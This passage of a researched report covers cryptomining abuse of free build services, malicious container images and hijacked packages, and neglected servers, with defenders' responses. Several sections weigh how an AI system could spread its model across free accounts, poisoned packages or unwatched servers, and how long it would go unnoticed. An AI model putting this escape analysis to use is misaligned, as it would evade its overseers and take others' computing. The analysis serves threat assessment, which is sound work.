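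Darktrace investigated only one gateway, though attackers have tried to mine on others. eSecurity Planet's *Wiz Finds Active LiteLLM and MCP Attacks Targeting AI Infrastructure* (2026) reports that Wiz, a cloud security company, ran decoy systems for 90 days and recorded mining among the attacks on LiteLLM gateways and other AI services. Decoys can show that attackers look for such systems, but not how many real gateways have been used for mining or how long the miners lasted.

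## Free cloud and software-build services used for mining

Miners can use other people's cloud machines without a stolen login because many providers offer a free tier, a limited version of a paid service that anyone can use at no charge. Providers do this to attract programmers who may pay later, and signing up often takes little more than an email address. A miner can open thousands of accounts and use all their free allowances for mining, a practice that security companies call freejacking. Because the miner owns the accounts, no customer gets an unexpected bill that could expose the abuse, so the provider has to detect it itself.

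### How a build service runs strangers' code

Many of the services that miners abuse exist to build and test software. Programmers on a shared project may change its code many times a day, and any change can break something. A continuous-integration (CI) service checks each change automatically. It starts a fresh virtual machine, copies the project onto it, runs commands the programmer wrote, reports the results and shuts the machine down. Projects differ so much that the service has to accept almost any command, including one that starts a mining program.

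The build machine lasts only until the job finishes or reaches a time limit. In 2022 GitHub, the largest site for storing and sharing code, gave each free account 2,000 minutes of build time a month, or about 33 hours. Miners lose little when the machine disappears, just as they lost little when a visitor closed a mining web page.

### The 2021 wave

Mining on build services goes back to at least 2014, according to *Robbery on DevOps* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2022), but it grew sharply when cryptocurrency prices rose. *Crypto miners are killing free CI*, by the build-service company LayerCI, put the total value of cryptocurrencies at $190 billion in January 2020 and $2 trillion in April 2021. In May 2021, The Record's *Crypto-mining gangs are running amok on free cloud computing platforms* named ten affected services.

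Some attackers used other people's projects to run mining programs on GitHub's machines. They copied a public project, added a miner to its automatic jobs and proposed the altered version to the project's owner. GitHub ran the jobs to test the proposal, whether or not the owner accepted it. Justin Perdok, a Dutch security engineer whose projects were among the targets, told The Record that a single attack could start up to 100 miners (*GitHub investigating crypto-mining campaign abusing its server infrastructure*). He found one account that had made hundreds of such proposals. When GitHub suspended accounts, the attackers registered new ones.

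Docker had the same problem with Docker Hub, which stores container images and also built them for free (Docker, 2021). Build hours doubled in April 2021, and by the end of the month the company had deactivated about 10,000 accounts for mining. About 2,200 more miners appeared the following week.

Most of this mining earned very little per machine. LayerCI described a GitHub user who submitted 717 changes in a month to a single practice project, which contained settings for five build services. The changes set off new mining jobs every hour and earned about $77 a month at the coin's peak price. Another user made about $2.50 a month from each copy of a miner. Li and colleagues estimated the miners' total revenue across all the services they studied at more than $20,000 a month.

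### PURPLEURCHIN and Automated Libra

In October 2022, *The Discovery of a Massive Cryptomining Operation Leveraging GitHub Actions* (Morin, 2022) described an operation that Sysdig named PURPLEURCHIN. Sysdig's researchers noticed suspicious behaviour in a container image and traced it to more than 30 accounts at GitHub, 900 at the build service Buddy and 2,000 at Heroku, which runs customers' web applications. The operator had automated almost everything, including sign-ups, confirmation emails and a private web page that showed earnings.

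Morin estimated that each free account cost GitHub $15 a month and other providers $7 to $10. At those rates, providers would lose more than $100,000 for each monero mined. Morin also calculated that the operator would need several thousand free accounts to earn $137, using about $103,000 of GitHub's resources. The $137 was probably the price of one monero at the time, so these are probably two versions of the same estimate.

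That is about $750 of computing for each dollar earned, 14 times the ratio Sysdig found for TeamTNT. However, Morin valued the computing at what a paying customer would have spent on GitHub's cheapest build machines, and GitHub's own costs were presumably lower. The operator was also mining obscure coins such as Tidecoin rather than Monero. The ratio is therefore a rough guide to the waste and doesn't measure how much money GitHub lost.

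Sysdig had found only a small part of the operation. In January 2023, *PurpleUrchin Bypasses CAPTCHA and Steals Cloud Platform Resources*, by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported on more than 250 gigabytes of the operator's own container data. Unit 42 calls the group behind the operation Automated Libra and places it in South Africa. The data showed more than 130,000 accounts across several providers, including 100,723 on Heroku, about 50 times as many as Sysdig had found there. Unit 42 traced the group's activity back to August 2019, about three years before Sysdig described the operation.

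At its peak in November 2022, the group was opening three to five GitHub accounts a minute, using software that solved the picture puzzles GitHub had set up to block automated programs. At that rate, it would open 4,320 to 7,200 accounts a day. Morin's figures imply that a free GitHub account earned about two cents a month, so a day's sign-ups would bring in roughly $86 to $144 if every account used its whole allowance. Unit 42 didn't measure how many accounts did so before GitHub closed them.

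### Why one account's load revealed little

Heavy processor use is a good sign of mining on a web page that should be idle, but it is normal on a build service, where compiling a large program or running its tests can keep every processor core busy. Li and colleagues therefore consider mining harder to detect there than in a browser. LayerCI's second miner also resembled normal work because it ran inside an automated web browser, which programmers often use on build services to test websites. An account that uses its full 33 hours could easily belong to a busy programmer.

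Some miners also limited their processor use. In *Cryptocurrency is a disaster* (2021), Drew DeVault, founder of the small code-hosting company SourceHut, lists this among the tricks that providers faced and also mentions miners hidden in the build instructions of free software projects. Trend Micro's *Unpacking Cloud-Based Cryptocurrency Miners That Abuse GitHub Actions and Azure Virtual Machines* describes a miner that used at most 70% of the processor. Most accounts didn't last long enough for a slow investigation anyway. PURPLEURCHIN created and used each of its GitHub projects within a day or two.

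Thousands of accounts controlled by one person tend to share some details. Li and colleagues searched GitHub projects and build logs for the pool address and the wallet that receives the coins, both of which a miner normally has to specify. They found 1,974 cases of mining involving 607 GitHub accounts but only 104 wallets, and grouped the cases into 30 campaigns. Some of the mining had lasted up to 33 months.

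PURPLEURCHIN would have been harder to find this way. Its GitHub jobs connected to the operator's own relay server, which passed the work on to the pools, and only that server held the wallet addresses. The operator also signed up through many network addresses, which Morin says made the accounts hard to link. But the jobs still had to contact the relay, and most of the GitHub usernames that Sysdig published were variations on "web", "app" and "linux", often followed by long strings of eights, sevens and fours. The group later switched to random names, but Unit 42 found that a template generated the jobs, and that one version always produced 64 of them, each with one of the same five configurations.

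The timing of sign-ups can be just as revealing. Aqua Security, a company that scans public container images, watched one group set up 92 accounts for storing images and 92 code projects in four days, all to run miners every hour. In another campaign, it counted about 30,000 mining sessions in three days. Aqua suspected that a third miner copied the same projects across several accounts to make each less noticeable and to have spares when a provider banned some of them. However, this also gives the provider more copies to compare.

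Payment records can also help reveal fraud. Unit 42 found unpaid balances on some of the group's accounts and concluded that it had used fake or stolen card details. One of the largest debts was only $190. A provider might assume that one such debt was due to an expired card, but hundreds of similar debts on new accounts would suggest fraud.

These comparisons can also flag innocent people. A class of 200 students might open accounts on the same afternoon, copy the same exercise and run identical jobs. Nobody in these investigations measured how many miners the comparisons would catch or how many honest users they would flag, and the researchers mostly worked backwards from projects they already suspected. Providers have more evidence because they hold every account's sign-up and payment records, but they rarely publish their methods. DeVault wrote that secrecy was a necessary part of the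 defence.

### What the providers changed

GitHub (2021) said it had spent thousands of hours fighting abuse. In April 2021 it began requiring a project's owner or another trusted member to approve automatic jobs from first-time contributors. It also redirected its penalties to the miners, because its systems had sometimes blocked the owners of the targeted projects instead. The approval rule only addressed miners who used other people's projects, so it did not stop PURPLEURCHIN, which ran jobs in its own projects and peaked on GitHub a year and a half later.

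From 17 May 2021, GitLab, a rival of GitHub, required new free users to provide a payment card before they could use its build machines (GitLab, 2021). It checked the card with a one-dollar authorisation, which it didn't charge, and then gave the user 400 free minutes. GitLab called the solution imperfect, but if a freejacking account earns about two cents a month, almost any cost of obtaining another valid card makes the account unprofitable.

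The card check is weaker against someone who already has stolen cards, and who can also use them to open paid accounts, which are worth much more than free ones. An engineer at the build service CodeShip told The Record that some miners paid the small fees for its accounts because doing so was much cheaper than renting machines from AWS.

Li and colleagues proposed slowing miners down instead of identifying them. Their system detects the steady, rapid memory access typical of mining and inserts short delays into any job that shows it. Delays hurt a miner more than a software test because the miner has to finish its work before the pool moves on to a new block. In their trials, the delays made mining unprofitable, while 94.3% of ordinary jobs took less than 10% longer. The system accepts some false alarms because they delay a programmer's work by only a few minutes and don't close the account.

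Several providers stopped offering free computing altogether. In 2021, Microsoft ended free build time for open-source projects on Azure Pipelines in February, SourceHut required paid accounts from 1 May, and Docker ended free builds on 18 June. Heroku announced in 2022 that it would start to shut down its free plans on 28 November, citing the "extraordinary amount of effort" it spent on fraud and abuse. Heroku didn't mention mining, and it also wanted to concentrate on paying customers, but mining appears to have been a substantial part of the problem, given the 100,723 accounts that Unit 42 found.

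It's hard to tell how much any of these measures reduced mining overall. Wayne Haber, a director of engineering at GitLab, told The Daily Swig that the level of abuse varied with the providers' defences and the value of the coins. A drop in mining after a new rule could therefore have come from a fall in coin prices. Miners could also move to another provider. Automated Libra's GitHub sign-ups peaked in the month that Heroku began closing its free plans, though that may be a coincidence.

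### The cost to honest users

Programmers first noticed the mining through delays. SourceHut said miners submitted so many jobs that normal users had to wait in long queues, and Docker and GitLab reported that their services slowed down at times. The remedies then affected far more people than just the miners, including about half the users of SourceHut's build service when SourceHut switched to paid accounts.

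A card check also excludes people who have no card. In *Preventing Crypto Mining abuse on SaaS*, a discussion on GitLab's forum, a student without one objected to the requirement. One suggestion was to give unverified accounts 60 minutes a month and reserve the full 400 minutes for people who provided a card. That would have let newcomers try the service, but it would also have let a miner with thousands of accounts collect 60 minutes on each.

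Heroku's free plans also had legitimate users. More than 20,000 people with diabetes, or parents of children with diabetes, used Heroku to run Nightscout, an application for monitoring blood glucose remotely, and most of them paid nothing. Heroku worked with Nightscout on instructions for moving to another plan, and its cheapest new plan for running applications cost $5 a month. It also gave students $13 of credit a month for a year through a GitHub programme, which had reached more than 17,000 students by the end of 2022. Students and open-source projects now had to show that they qualified for help that had been open to anyone.

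### What small, short allowances can support

Free allowances would also suit other work that, like mining, splits into independent pieces. Someone could give each machine a small AI model and a few hundred documents to sort, as long as the machine sent its answers elsewhere before it shut down. The total computing time could be large. At three accounts a minute and 2,000 free minutes per account, Automated Libra was in theory gaining 6,000 minutes of machine time every minute, enough to run 6,000 machines continuously.

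Those 6,000 machines wouldn't add up to one powerful computer, however. Each free GitHub machine had two processor cores and 8 gigabytes of memory, too little to hold a large language model, and even a small model would have to be downloaded again for every new job. A program that had to save its progress between jobs would also need permanent storage elsewhere. Automated Libra apparently reserved full servers for the websites that tracked its mining. An AI system that moved between free accounts would need similar servers, and a provider or investigator who found them could disrupt all the accounts at once.

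Some companies offer free graphics-processor time through notebooks, which are web pages where people write and run code. These would be more useful for AI than free build machines because they could run larger models, and run them faster. The build-service cases date mostly from 2020 to 2022 and involved ordinary processors, so they are weak evidence of how quickly a notebook provider would notice someone running a model across many accounts.

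## Miners hidden in container images and software packages

Someone who mines on free accounts has to keep opening new ones. It takes less effort to hide a miner in software that other people download, usually a container image or a software package. Everyone who installs it supplies a machine, so a single upload can reach thousands of computers without the uploader breaking into any of them.

### How one upload spreads

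A server can start any number of identical containers from one container image, so companies use images to set up new machines quickly. Many images come from Docker Hub, where anyone can publish one.

A package is ready-made code that programmers use in their own software, and a package registry is a site that stores packages for download. The main registries are npm for JavaScript and PyPI for Python. Packages often need other packages, called dependencies, which the installation program fetches automatically.

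Suppose a photo-sorting program needs a package that reads image files, which needs another package to unpack compressed data. At noon, an intruder publishes a malicious version of the unpacking package. People who install the photo program that afternoon may receive the malicious version, though most have never heard of the package, and their computers will run the intruder's code with the same permissions as the rest of the program. People who installed the program that morning keep the clean version until they update.

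### Malicious images on Docker Hub

*Cryptojacking invades cloud. How modern containerization trend is exploited by attackers* (2018), by the security company Kromtech, describes 17 malicious images from the Docker Hub account docker123321. Some had the names of common server programs, such as Tomcat and MySQL. At least eight started miners, and eight others gave the intruder control of the server. Together, the images had about 5 million downloads. A Monero wallet named in one of the mining scripts had received 544.74 monero, worth about $90,000. Kromtech thought it very likely that the money came from hijacked cloud servers.

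GBHackers, a security news site, dates the first complaint about these images to 1 September 2017. Docker removed them on 10 May 2018, after the security company Fortinet had published a report on them, according to Threatpost. In the 251 days between, the account's owner created 14 of the 17 images. Docker may have been slow partly because Docker Hub had no convenient way to report an image, so users complained on GitHub and Twitter instead. *Malicious image reporting (coin miners in Minecraft images)*, a post on Docker's forum, describes the same difficulty in reporting two miners disguised as Minecraft game servers.

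Mining load probably didn't prompt the first complaint. The three images that existed by then contained no miner, although the intruder could have used the server access they provided to install one. CyberScoop pointed out that removing the images did not protect servers that had already downloaded them.

In 2021, Unit 42 found 30 mining images on Docker Hub from ten accounts, with more than 20 million downloads in total. It estimated that the images had earned $200,000, but the true figure could be much lower or higher because only half of them used mining pools that publish earnings, and Unit 42 extrapolated from those to the rest. The count of 30 is probably too low, because Unit 42 could detect only simple miners and counted an image only if its wallet matched one from an earlier attack.

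About half of the downloads came from a campaign that Unit 42 had already described. Unit 42 then knew of one account, azurenql, with six images and just over two million downloads. Shared wallets and pool logins later linked the campaign to four more accounts.

Sysdig scanned more than 250,000 Docker Hub images from unverified publishers and identified 1,652 as malicious, or about 1 in 150, according to CNCF's *Researchers at Sysdig find over 1650 malicious containers in public Docker Hub*. Images containing miners were the largest group. Most of the attackers had uploaded only a couple of images each, so banning any one attacker made little difference.

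### Why downloads overstate the number of infected machines

Docker Hub counts every download, whether or not anyone runs the image. One victim can account for many downloads, as in the AWS campaign, and a researcher who downloads an image to study it also adds to the count. Threatpost reported that nobody could tell how often Docker Hub's users had run the 17 images.

The earnings suggest that a typical download led to very little mining. The 2018 set earned about 1.8 cents per download and the 2021 set about one cent. At Coinhive's 2018 rates, a browser mining without stopping would have earned 1.8 cents in between five hours and a day, and most servers are faster than a browser on a home computer. Either most downloads led to no mining at all or the miners soon stopped, but the earnings alone don't show which.

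Many of the downloads were not the server owner's choice. A server owner quoted in the comments on LWN's *Backdoored images downloaded 5 million times finally removed from Docker Hub* (2018) said a faulty firewall setting had exposed a server's Docker controls to the internet, and an intruder had used them to run one of the images. In October 2021, Trend Micro saw attackers do the same with images stored in Docker Hub accounts that were either TeamTNT's own or hijacked.

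The two methods can also work together. Trend Micro's *Malicious Docker Hub Container Images Used for Cryptocurrency Mining* describes an image called "alpine", named after a popular image that programmers build their own images from. Any container started from the malicious image searched the internet for exposed Docker servers and ran a second image on each one it found. One programmer who used it by mistake could therefore cause many downloads on other people's servers. These attackers used Docker Hub partly as a convenient place to store a miner. Hijacked packages are a clearer example of owners installing a miner themselves.

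### ua-parser-js: four hours in October 2021

The npm package ua-parser-js identifies a website visitor's browser and device. In October 2021, it had nearly 8 million downloads a week, and about 1,200 other packages depended on it. On 22 October, an intruder took over the developer's npm account and published three malicious versions. A script in them installed a miner and a password-stealing program on Windows and Linux computers, according to CERT-EU's *NPM library UA-Parser-JS hijacked* (2021).

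The intruder chose the version numbers carefully, publishing 0.7.29, 0.8.0 and 1.0.0 when the project was still on version 0.7. The security company Truesec explained that the two higher numbers increased the package's reach, because projects that use it differ in how large an update they accept automatically.

The developer, Faisal Salman, noticed the attack because spam from hundreds of websites suddenly flooded his email. He suspected that the intruder had arranged the spam to hide npm's automatic messages about the new versions, according to CNCF's *Compromise of NPM package ua-parser-js*. "Luckily the effect is quite the contrary," he wrote, as quoted in Node Weekly's *Developer moves quickly to address vulnerabilities after his account was compromised*. Users also quickly reported the problem on GitHub.

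Rapid7's *NPM Library (ua-parser-js) Hijacked* (2021) reports that the malicious versions were online from 12:15 to about 16:20 GMT. The package's average download rate implies about 190,000 downloads in four hours. Far fewer computers probably ran the miner, because many projects would have requested an older version and some would have downloaded the package more than once.

An attentive company could have blocked this miner in advance, because Sonatype, which sells tools for checking packages, had already found the same file in three new npm packages. At least one of them imitated ua-parser-js. npm removed all three on 15 October, the day it received a report, and the same miner appeared in the real ua-parser-js a week later.

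### Ultralytics: two attacks in four days

Ultralytics is a Python package for recognising objects in images. In December 2024, an intruder tampered with stored files that the project's automated build process on GitHub used. That process then built a package containing code to download and run XMRig, and published it on PyPI as version 8.3.41.

*Ultralytics PyPI Package Compromised Through GitHub Actions Cache Poisoning* (Gooding, 2024) gives the times from PyPI's logs. The version appeared at 20:51 UTC on 4 December and stayed available for 12 hours and 24 minutes. Three and a half hours after its removal, the same build process published version 8.3.42, which also carried the miner and stayed available for an hour.

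Several people noticed different signs of the first attack. A developer compared the package on PyPI with the project's public code on GitHub and found that the two didn't match, according to TechTarget's *Ultralytics YOLO AI model compromised in supply chain attack*. Another user reported that their processor ran at 100% after they updated to version 8.3.41. Google banned others from Colab, its notebook service, for "suspected abusive activity", according to *Ultralytics Python Package Compromise Deploys Cryptominer* (Schulz, Tracey and colleagues, 2024).

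The Colab bans show how quickly a notebook provider can react. Users were reporting them on 5 December, so Google had acted within about a day of the malicious release. But Google may have recognised XMRig or its connection to a mining pool, and neither sign would appear if someone ran a language model instead. Google also banned people who didn't know they were mining.

Some victims hadn't chosen to install Ultralytics. ComfyUI, the maker of a program for generating images with AI, explained that several popular add-ons for its program depended on the package. Someone who installed one of these add-ons while the infected version was available could receive the miner too. Updating an add-on usually left the old version of Ultralytics in place, so people who already had the package were mostly safe.

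About 36 hours after the removal of 8.3.42, the intruder published two more malicious versions, using an upload key that the project had failed to cancel. PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024) describes how publishing records helped investigators separate the two attacks. PyPI had valid signed records for the first two malicious versions because the project's own build process had produced them. It had none for the last two, and the project's code on GitHub had no matching change. Installation programs that checked for these records could have warned users about the second attack but not the first.

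### Stealing keys without using the processor

Version 8.3.45, the first of the second pair, copied the computer's environment variables, settings that often include passwords and access keys, and sent them to the intruder. It contained no miner. The last version, 8.3.46, installed XMRig again. The two kinds of attack are easy to compare because three versions of the same package contained a miner and one contained only code that stole data.

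Schulz and colleagues could read the first 100 messages that Linux computers sent to the intruder, which arrived within 43 seconds. Each run of the code sent two messages, so these came from about 50 runs, at 24 network addresses. A miner would have earned almost nothing in that time, but the intruder already had whatever keys those runs had exposed. Removing the package or noticing a busy processor afterwards couldn't undo the theft.

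Of the 50 runs, 44 took place on GitHub's build machines, which are poor places to mine because they exist only for the length of a job. They are still useful to a thief, since build jobs often hold the keys for publishing software or using a company's cloud account. Someone with a stolen cloud key can rent machines in the victim's name and mine on those. William Woodruff of the security company Trail of Bits told the project that it was "very lucky" the intruder had only installed miners, but the contents of 8.3.45 suggest that his assessment was too optimistic.

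Attackers seem to be using malicious packages less for mining and more for stealing credentials. Ilkka Turunen described this shift away from "noisy cryptomining" in an August 2026 opinion piece for TechRadar, *How open-source malware is re-targeting UK supply chains*, and the major attacks of 2026 support the claim. In March, intruders stole credentials from the build system of Trivy, a security scanner made by Aqua Security. Researchers linked the group responsible to a worm that spread through nearly 50 npm packages, according to iTnews' *"CanisterWorm" supply chain malware attacks npm*. The group's data-stealing malware searched for keys to Amazon, Google and Microsoft cloud accounts, among others.

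The best-documented package hijack of 2026 didn't involve mining either. On 31 March, an intruder took over an npm account belonging to a maintainer of axios, a package with more than 100 million downloads a week, and published two versions that installed a program to control the victim's computer remotely. Datadog Security Labs reported that npm removed them after about three hours.

### Whether the load gave the miners away

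High processor use helped expose only one of these hijacked packages, Ultralytics, and even there the mismatch in the code appears to have mattered more. TechTarget doesn't explain why the developer compared the two copies of the package, so a slow computer could have prompted the check. The ua-parser-js developer noticed spam. The malicious versions of axios did no mining that could attract attention, yet npm removed them after about three hours, sooner than the malicious ua-parser-js versions or the first malicious version of Ultralytics were removed.

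A package's popularity seems to matter more. When a package has millions of downloads, someone is likely to examine a new version within hours. A hijacked package also has an honest developer who can recognise a version they didn't publish. A package that the attacker created has no such developer and often has few users.

An obscure npm package, @0xengine/xmlrpc, mined cryptocurrency and stole data, yet it remained active for more than a year, until November 2024. Checkmarx's *Dozens of Machines Infected* describes it as a working tool that turned malicious in later versions. If the load from mining reliably exposed miners, someone should have noticed this one much sooner. Data thieves and other malicious packages can last even longer. *Long-Running NPM Malware Campaign Accumulates 40,000 Downloads* (Arghire, 2026) reports on eight malicious npm packages, the first dating from August 2023.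 These few cases can't establish how much a miner's load shortens its life, especially since the longest-lived miners may still be undiscovered. But they suggest that load matters less than whether anyone is checking the package.

### A miner fits in a package, but a large model doesn't

In the June 2026 attack on an AI gateway, the download that apparently contained XMRig was only 3.42 megabytes. A miner that small can easily fit inside a package. Even so, the malicious Ultralytics versions downloaded their miner separately, and the mining images in the 2018 Docker Hub set fetched outside files after they started. Some of those files had names ending in .jpg but contained commands. A separate download gives a defender another connection to look for, and the attack fails on new machines if someone takes the file down.

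The weights of a large language model can take up tens or hundreds of gigabytes. A 40-gigabyte model is about 12,000 times the size of that miner, and a server with a one-gigabit connection would need more than five minutes at full speed to download it. A transfer that large would be unusual on a company's accounting server but less surprising on a machine used for AI, because AI software often downloads a model the first time someone runs it. A container image could include the weights, as some legitimate images do, but every new server would still have to download them with the image.

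A poisoned package also reaches many machines that couldn't run a large model. GitHub's small build machines accounted for 44 of the 50 Linux runs of Ultralytics 8.3.45. Of the other six, two were on Colab machines with graphics processors and four were on SageMaker, Amazon's service for building AI models. But automatic build jobs tend to install a new version before people do, so the first 43 seconds probably understate the share of more powerful machines.

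## Neglected servers and how long miners survive on them

The obscure npm package that mined for more than a year probably lasted because hardly anyone checked it, and whole servers can go unchecked in the same way. An orphaned server is still running and reachable over a network, but nobody is responsible for it. Suppose a developer rents a server to test a new website, then the company drops the project and the developer leaves. The server stays on because the company keeps paying for it as part of a larger bill. Nobody installs security updates or looks at its monitoring data, and an intruder who guesses the password could mine there until the company cancels the rental.

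Orphaned servers are hard to count because a company that has forgotten a server has probably left it off its inventory too, and an internet scan can show that a machine responds but not whether anyone maintains it. Counts of exposed software give only a rough idea of how many there are. Lumelsky and Elbaz (2025) reported in *ShadowRay 2.0* that more than 230,000 internet-facing servers were running Ray, a program that AI developers use to spread work across many machines, but some of those were decoys and many belonged to active start-ups and research labs. The article is also inconsistent about how much that number had grown, describing the increase both as tenfold and as a rise from "the few thousand" in early 2024.

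A server in daily use can also be neglected, if nobody checks what else it is running. *The Vollgar Campaign*, by the security research team Guardicore Labs, describes one that an attacker used in 2020 to control a large mining operation. The machine, in China, still ran its owners' database as usual, although more than one criminal group had broken into it. The team found almost ten backdoors, or hidden ways back in. The intruders' programs were in the list of running tasks and their accounts were among the administrators, but the owners had apparently noticed neither.

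### How long the Vollgar miners lasted

Starting in May 2018, the Vollgar attacker guessed the passwords of Windows database servers and used the servers to mine Monero and a little-known coin called Vollar. Guardicore Labs worked out how long the infections lasted from the attacker's log files. Such logs are better evidence than victims' reports because they can include machines whose owners never noticed the infection.

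According to Packet Storm's *A Crypto Mining Botnet Has Been Hijacking MSSQL Servers*, about 60% of the machines stayed infected for no more than two days. Almost 20% stayed infected for more than a week, some for more than two weeks. Guardicore Labs thought that the servers infected for more than a week either had security software that missed the miner or, very likely, had none. Guardicore doesn't explain how the short infections ended. Administrators may have cleaned many of those machines, but some owners may have switched theirs off, and rival attackers may have removed some of the miners.

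Long infections account for more of the mining than their number suggests. Suppose an attacker infects 100 servers and keeps 60 of them for one day, 20 for four days and 20 for 14 days. The 20 servers that last longest supply 280 of the 420 server-days of mining, or two-thirds. The attacker in this example therefore depends mainly on the few owners who don't check their servers.

Removing a miner didn't always keep it off a server. Guardicore Labs found that 10% of the victims were reinfected, and suspected that administrators often delete the malware without finding out how it got in. If the attacker got in by guessing a weak password, the same guess will work until someone changes it.

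The campaign lasted far longer than most of the infections. Guardicore Labs estimated that the attacker infected about 3,000 servers a day, easily enough to replace the ones that dropped out. The attacker can't have infected that many new servers every day for two years, since the total would be more than 2 million and Guardicore Labs estimated that there were only about half a million such database servers. The daily figure may describe only the busiest period, or count some servers more than once. According to Security Boulevard's *Guardicore Labs* (2020), one of the researchers believed the short infections helped explain why the operation had gone undetected for so long.

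### The 2020 supercomputer intrusions

In May 2020, intruders broke into supercomputers in Britain, Germany, Switzerland and elsewhere. Infosecurity Magazine reported that they used stolen logins to move from one centre to the next. Researchers log in from their own institutions to run jobs on these machines, and many have accounts at several centres, so one stolen login could lead to others.

CloudSEK's *Malicious crypto miners compromise academic data centers* (2020) reports that the security team at EGI, a European federation of research computing centres, found some hijacked machines mining Monero and others relaying the miners' traffic or the intruders' own connections. CryptoSlate reports that in one case the miner ran only at night, presumably to avoid detection.

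It is unclear how many of the supercomputers were used for mining. EGI (2020) confirmed that mining malware had affected some facilities in Europe, but had no evidence of an attack on its own centres. According to The Block's *Academic super-computers targeted by malicious crypto miners* (2020), the University of Edinburgh, which had taken its ARCHER supercomputer offline, called reports linking the incident to mining "incorrect". James Davenport, who led the response at the University of Bath, also doubts that mining was the motive and suspects it was camouflage. The intrusions are therefore better evidence of how closely people watched these machines than of how long miners survived on them.

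*An Attack on the Nation's Supercomputers* (Davenport, 2026) gives a detailed timeline for Bath's machine, Balena, which had about 3,000 processor cores and 400 users. Bath later treated 3 May as the start of the attack. Its staff heard nothing until late on 11 May, when the system's manager, who was on paternity leave, forwarded an email about problems at ARCHER. On the evening of 12 May, Balena's administrator still saw no sign that the intruder had gained full control. The administrator changed their mind the next afternoon and took the machine offline, ten days after the date Bath gave for the start of the attack.

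The warning had reached Britain through Cray, a supercomputer manufacturer. The Jülich research centre in Germany told Cray's German branch, which told the British branch, which told Edinburgh. At Bath, Davenport then found that the email system was marking messages about the incident as spam.

Balena, a supercomputer at the University of Bath, cost £1.2 million and had not been forgotten, but it was hard to maintain. Users could run jobs for up to a week, so emptying the machine for an update could take a week or more, and Bath updated it only about once a year. Davenport thinks an update would probably not have helped, because the intruders seem to have used a flaw that nobody knew about. Infosecurity Magazine reported a claim that they used a flaw catalogued in 2019, in which case more frequent updates might have stopped them. High processor use would also have been a poor warning sign,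 since universities try to keep their supercomputers busy.

### Miners on Ray clusters

Companies now run many powerful machines for AI, and some are as exposed as the Vollgar databases. Ray, software that manages groups of machines called clusters, accepts jobs from anyone who can reach its control page. Its developers don't consider this a flaw because they intend Ray only for closed networks, but many users connect it to the open internet anyway. In early November 2025, Lumelsky and Elbaz of the security company Oligo found attackers sending mining jobs to exposed clusters.

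The attackers may have been active since September 2024, some 14 months earlier. As with Vollgar, that is the possible age of the campaign, and Lumelsky and Elbaz don't report how long any one cluster mined. They describe one hijacked cluster of more than 1,000 machines, about 60% of them running at full load, that would cost over $3 million a year at standard rental prices. The mining may not have raised the bill, as on other machines rented around the clock.

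Oligo tried to disrupt the campaign by reporting the GitLab account from which infected machines fetched new instructions every 15 minutes. GitLab removed it on 5 November, and the attackers had a replacement on GitHub five days later. When GitHub blocked that one on 17 November, the attackers opened another within two hours. Taking down an account could interrupt the updates, but it didn't remove miners already running or close the exposed control pages.

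### PoeLLM

On 7 October 2026, Black Lotus Labs, the research team of the American network company Lumen, published findings on a program it calls PoeLLM. The program had infected more than 3,400 servers since April (Kapko, 2026, *PoeLLM malware has assembled a sweeping botnet*). It mines cryptocurrency on these servers and uses them to find and attack others. Most victims appeared to be running outdated AI software such as LiteLLM, the gateway program that attackers had also targeted in other campaigns, or Ollama, which runs language models on the owner's own machine. Hundreds of others ran a document converter called Gotenberg or a software development tool called Gitea (Markovic, 2026, *Cryptomining botnet hides C2 addresses in GitHub poem, infects over 3,400 servers*).

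Neglect seems to have helped the attacker. Tom's Hardware's *Cryptomining malware used poetry to infect more than 3,400 servers, researchers say* reports that a fix for the vulnerability most likely used to get into LiteLLM had been available since April. Markovic says the attacker's large-scale scanning for targets began in May, so owners who installed updates promptly would probably have avoided infection.

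Infected machines worked out the address of their control server from four words in a poem on GitHub that would not look suspicious to a casual reader. Black Lotus Labs discovered the operation through its network traffic in early June. While studying a flaw in a different product, the researchers saw a hijacked device contact the control server and then start scanning for other vulnerable machines. They later found that most of the first 900 victims had also contacted a Russian mining service. The first version of the poem dated from 13 April, so the operation was seven or eight weeks old when the researchers discovered it.

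The published totals allow a rough estimate of how long PoeLLM stayed on each server. Ankura (2026) puts the peak at about 800 active machines a day. Even if 800 had been active on every one of the 177 days from 13 April to 7 October, that would be 141,600 days of activity shared among 3,400 servers:

800 × 177 / 3,400 ≈ 42 days per server

The true average is probably well below 42 days, since most days were below the peak. However, Lumen may not have seen every infected machine every day, and some infections were presumably continuing in October. An average can also hide a small group of servers that stay infected for months, as the Vollgar figures suggest.

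### What ends a long stay

A crash or restart often stops a miner only briefly. Akamai's *Decentralized Threat* describes a miner, caught on a decoy Ollama server, that had added a scheduled task to relaunch it if it stopped. Like the one in the Ray campaign, the task ran every 15 minutes. A crash is more likely to end the mining by giving someone a reason to inspect the machine, where the scheduled task is evidence of the intruder.

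A bill can expose an orphaned server even if mining adds nothing to it. An accountant who asks what a rented server is for and gets no answer may cancel it without learning that it was mining. On a server the company owns, mining adds only the cost of electricity, which usually appears on the bill for the whole building.

Old servers are eventually replaced, which removes the miner unless someone copies the infected software to the new machine. But if the new server has the same weak password, the attacker can return, as happened to many of the reinfected Vollgar victims if Guardicore Labs is right. Reinstalling the software carries a similar risk. Bath put Balena back into service on 22 May 2020 with an updated version of its old operating system, but it didn't know how the intruder had gained full control, so it couldn't be sure that the same method would no longer work.

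Some of the best-documented intrusions ended because outsiders reported them. Other centres told Bath about its intruder, and Microsoft told USAID about its miner. But an orphaned server has no one to act on such a report, which may go to the address of someone who left years ago. The hosting company or network operator could still disconnect the machine, but would risk cutting off a customer who needs it.

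Some owners shut down much more than the infected machines. In November 2018 St Francis Xavier University in Canada disabled all its network systems to stop a mining attack and find out how far it had spread, according to CERT-EU. This ended the mining but severely disrupted the university's own work.

### Whether neglected machines are also weak

Forgotten servers are probably weaker than average. A company is more likely to remember an expensive machine, because someone wants to use it or stop paying for it. A server that has run unattended for years also has old hardware. Such a machine can still mine Monero, but it may have too little memory to run a large language model. Attackers who have a choice also look for better machines. Some programs in the Ray campaign checked for at least four processor cores, and the attackers later raised the minimum to eight.

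The PoeLLM victims are harder to judge. A LiteLLM server is mainly a gateway, so it can be a cheap machine with no graphics processor. An Ollama server has to run a model itself, though possibly a small one. An intruder may find that model already installed and not need to download any weights. Ryan English of Black Lotus Labs told Kapko that PoeLLM could let the attacker abuse models on its victims' servers, but his team was still investigating what the attacker had done beyond mining and scanning.

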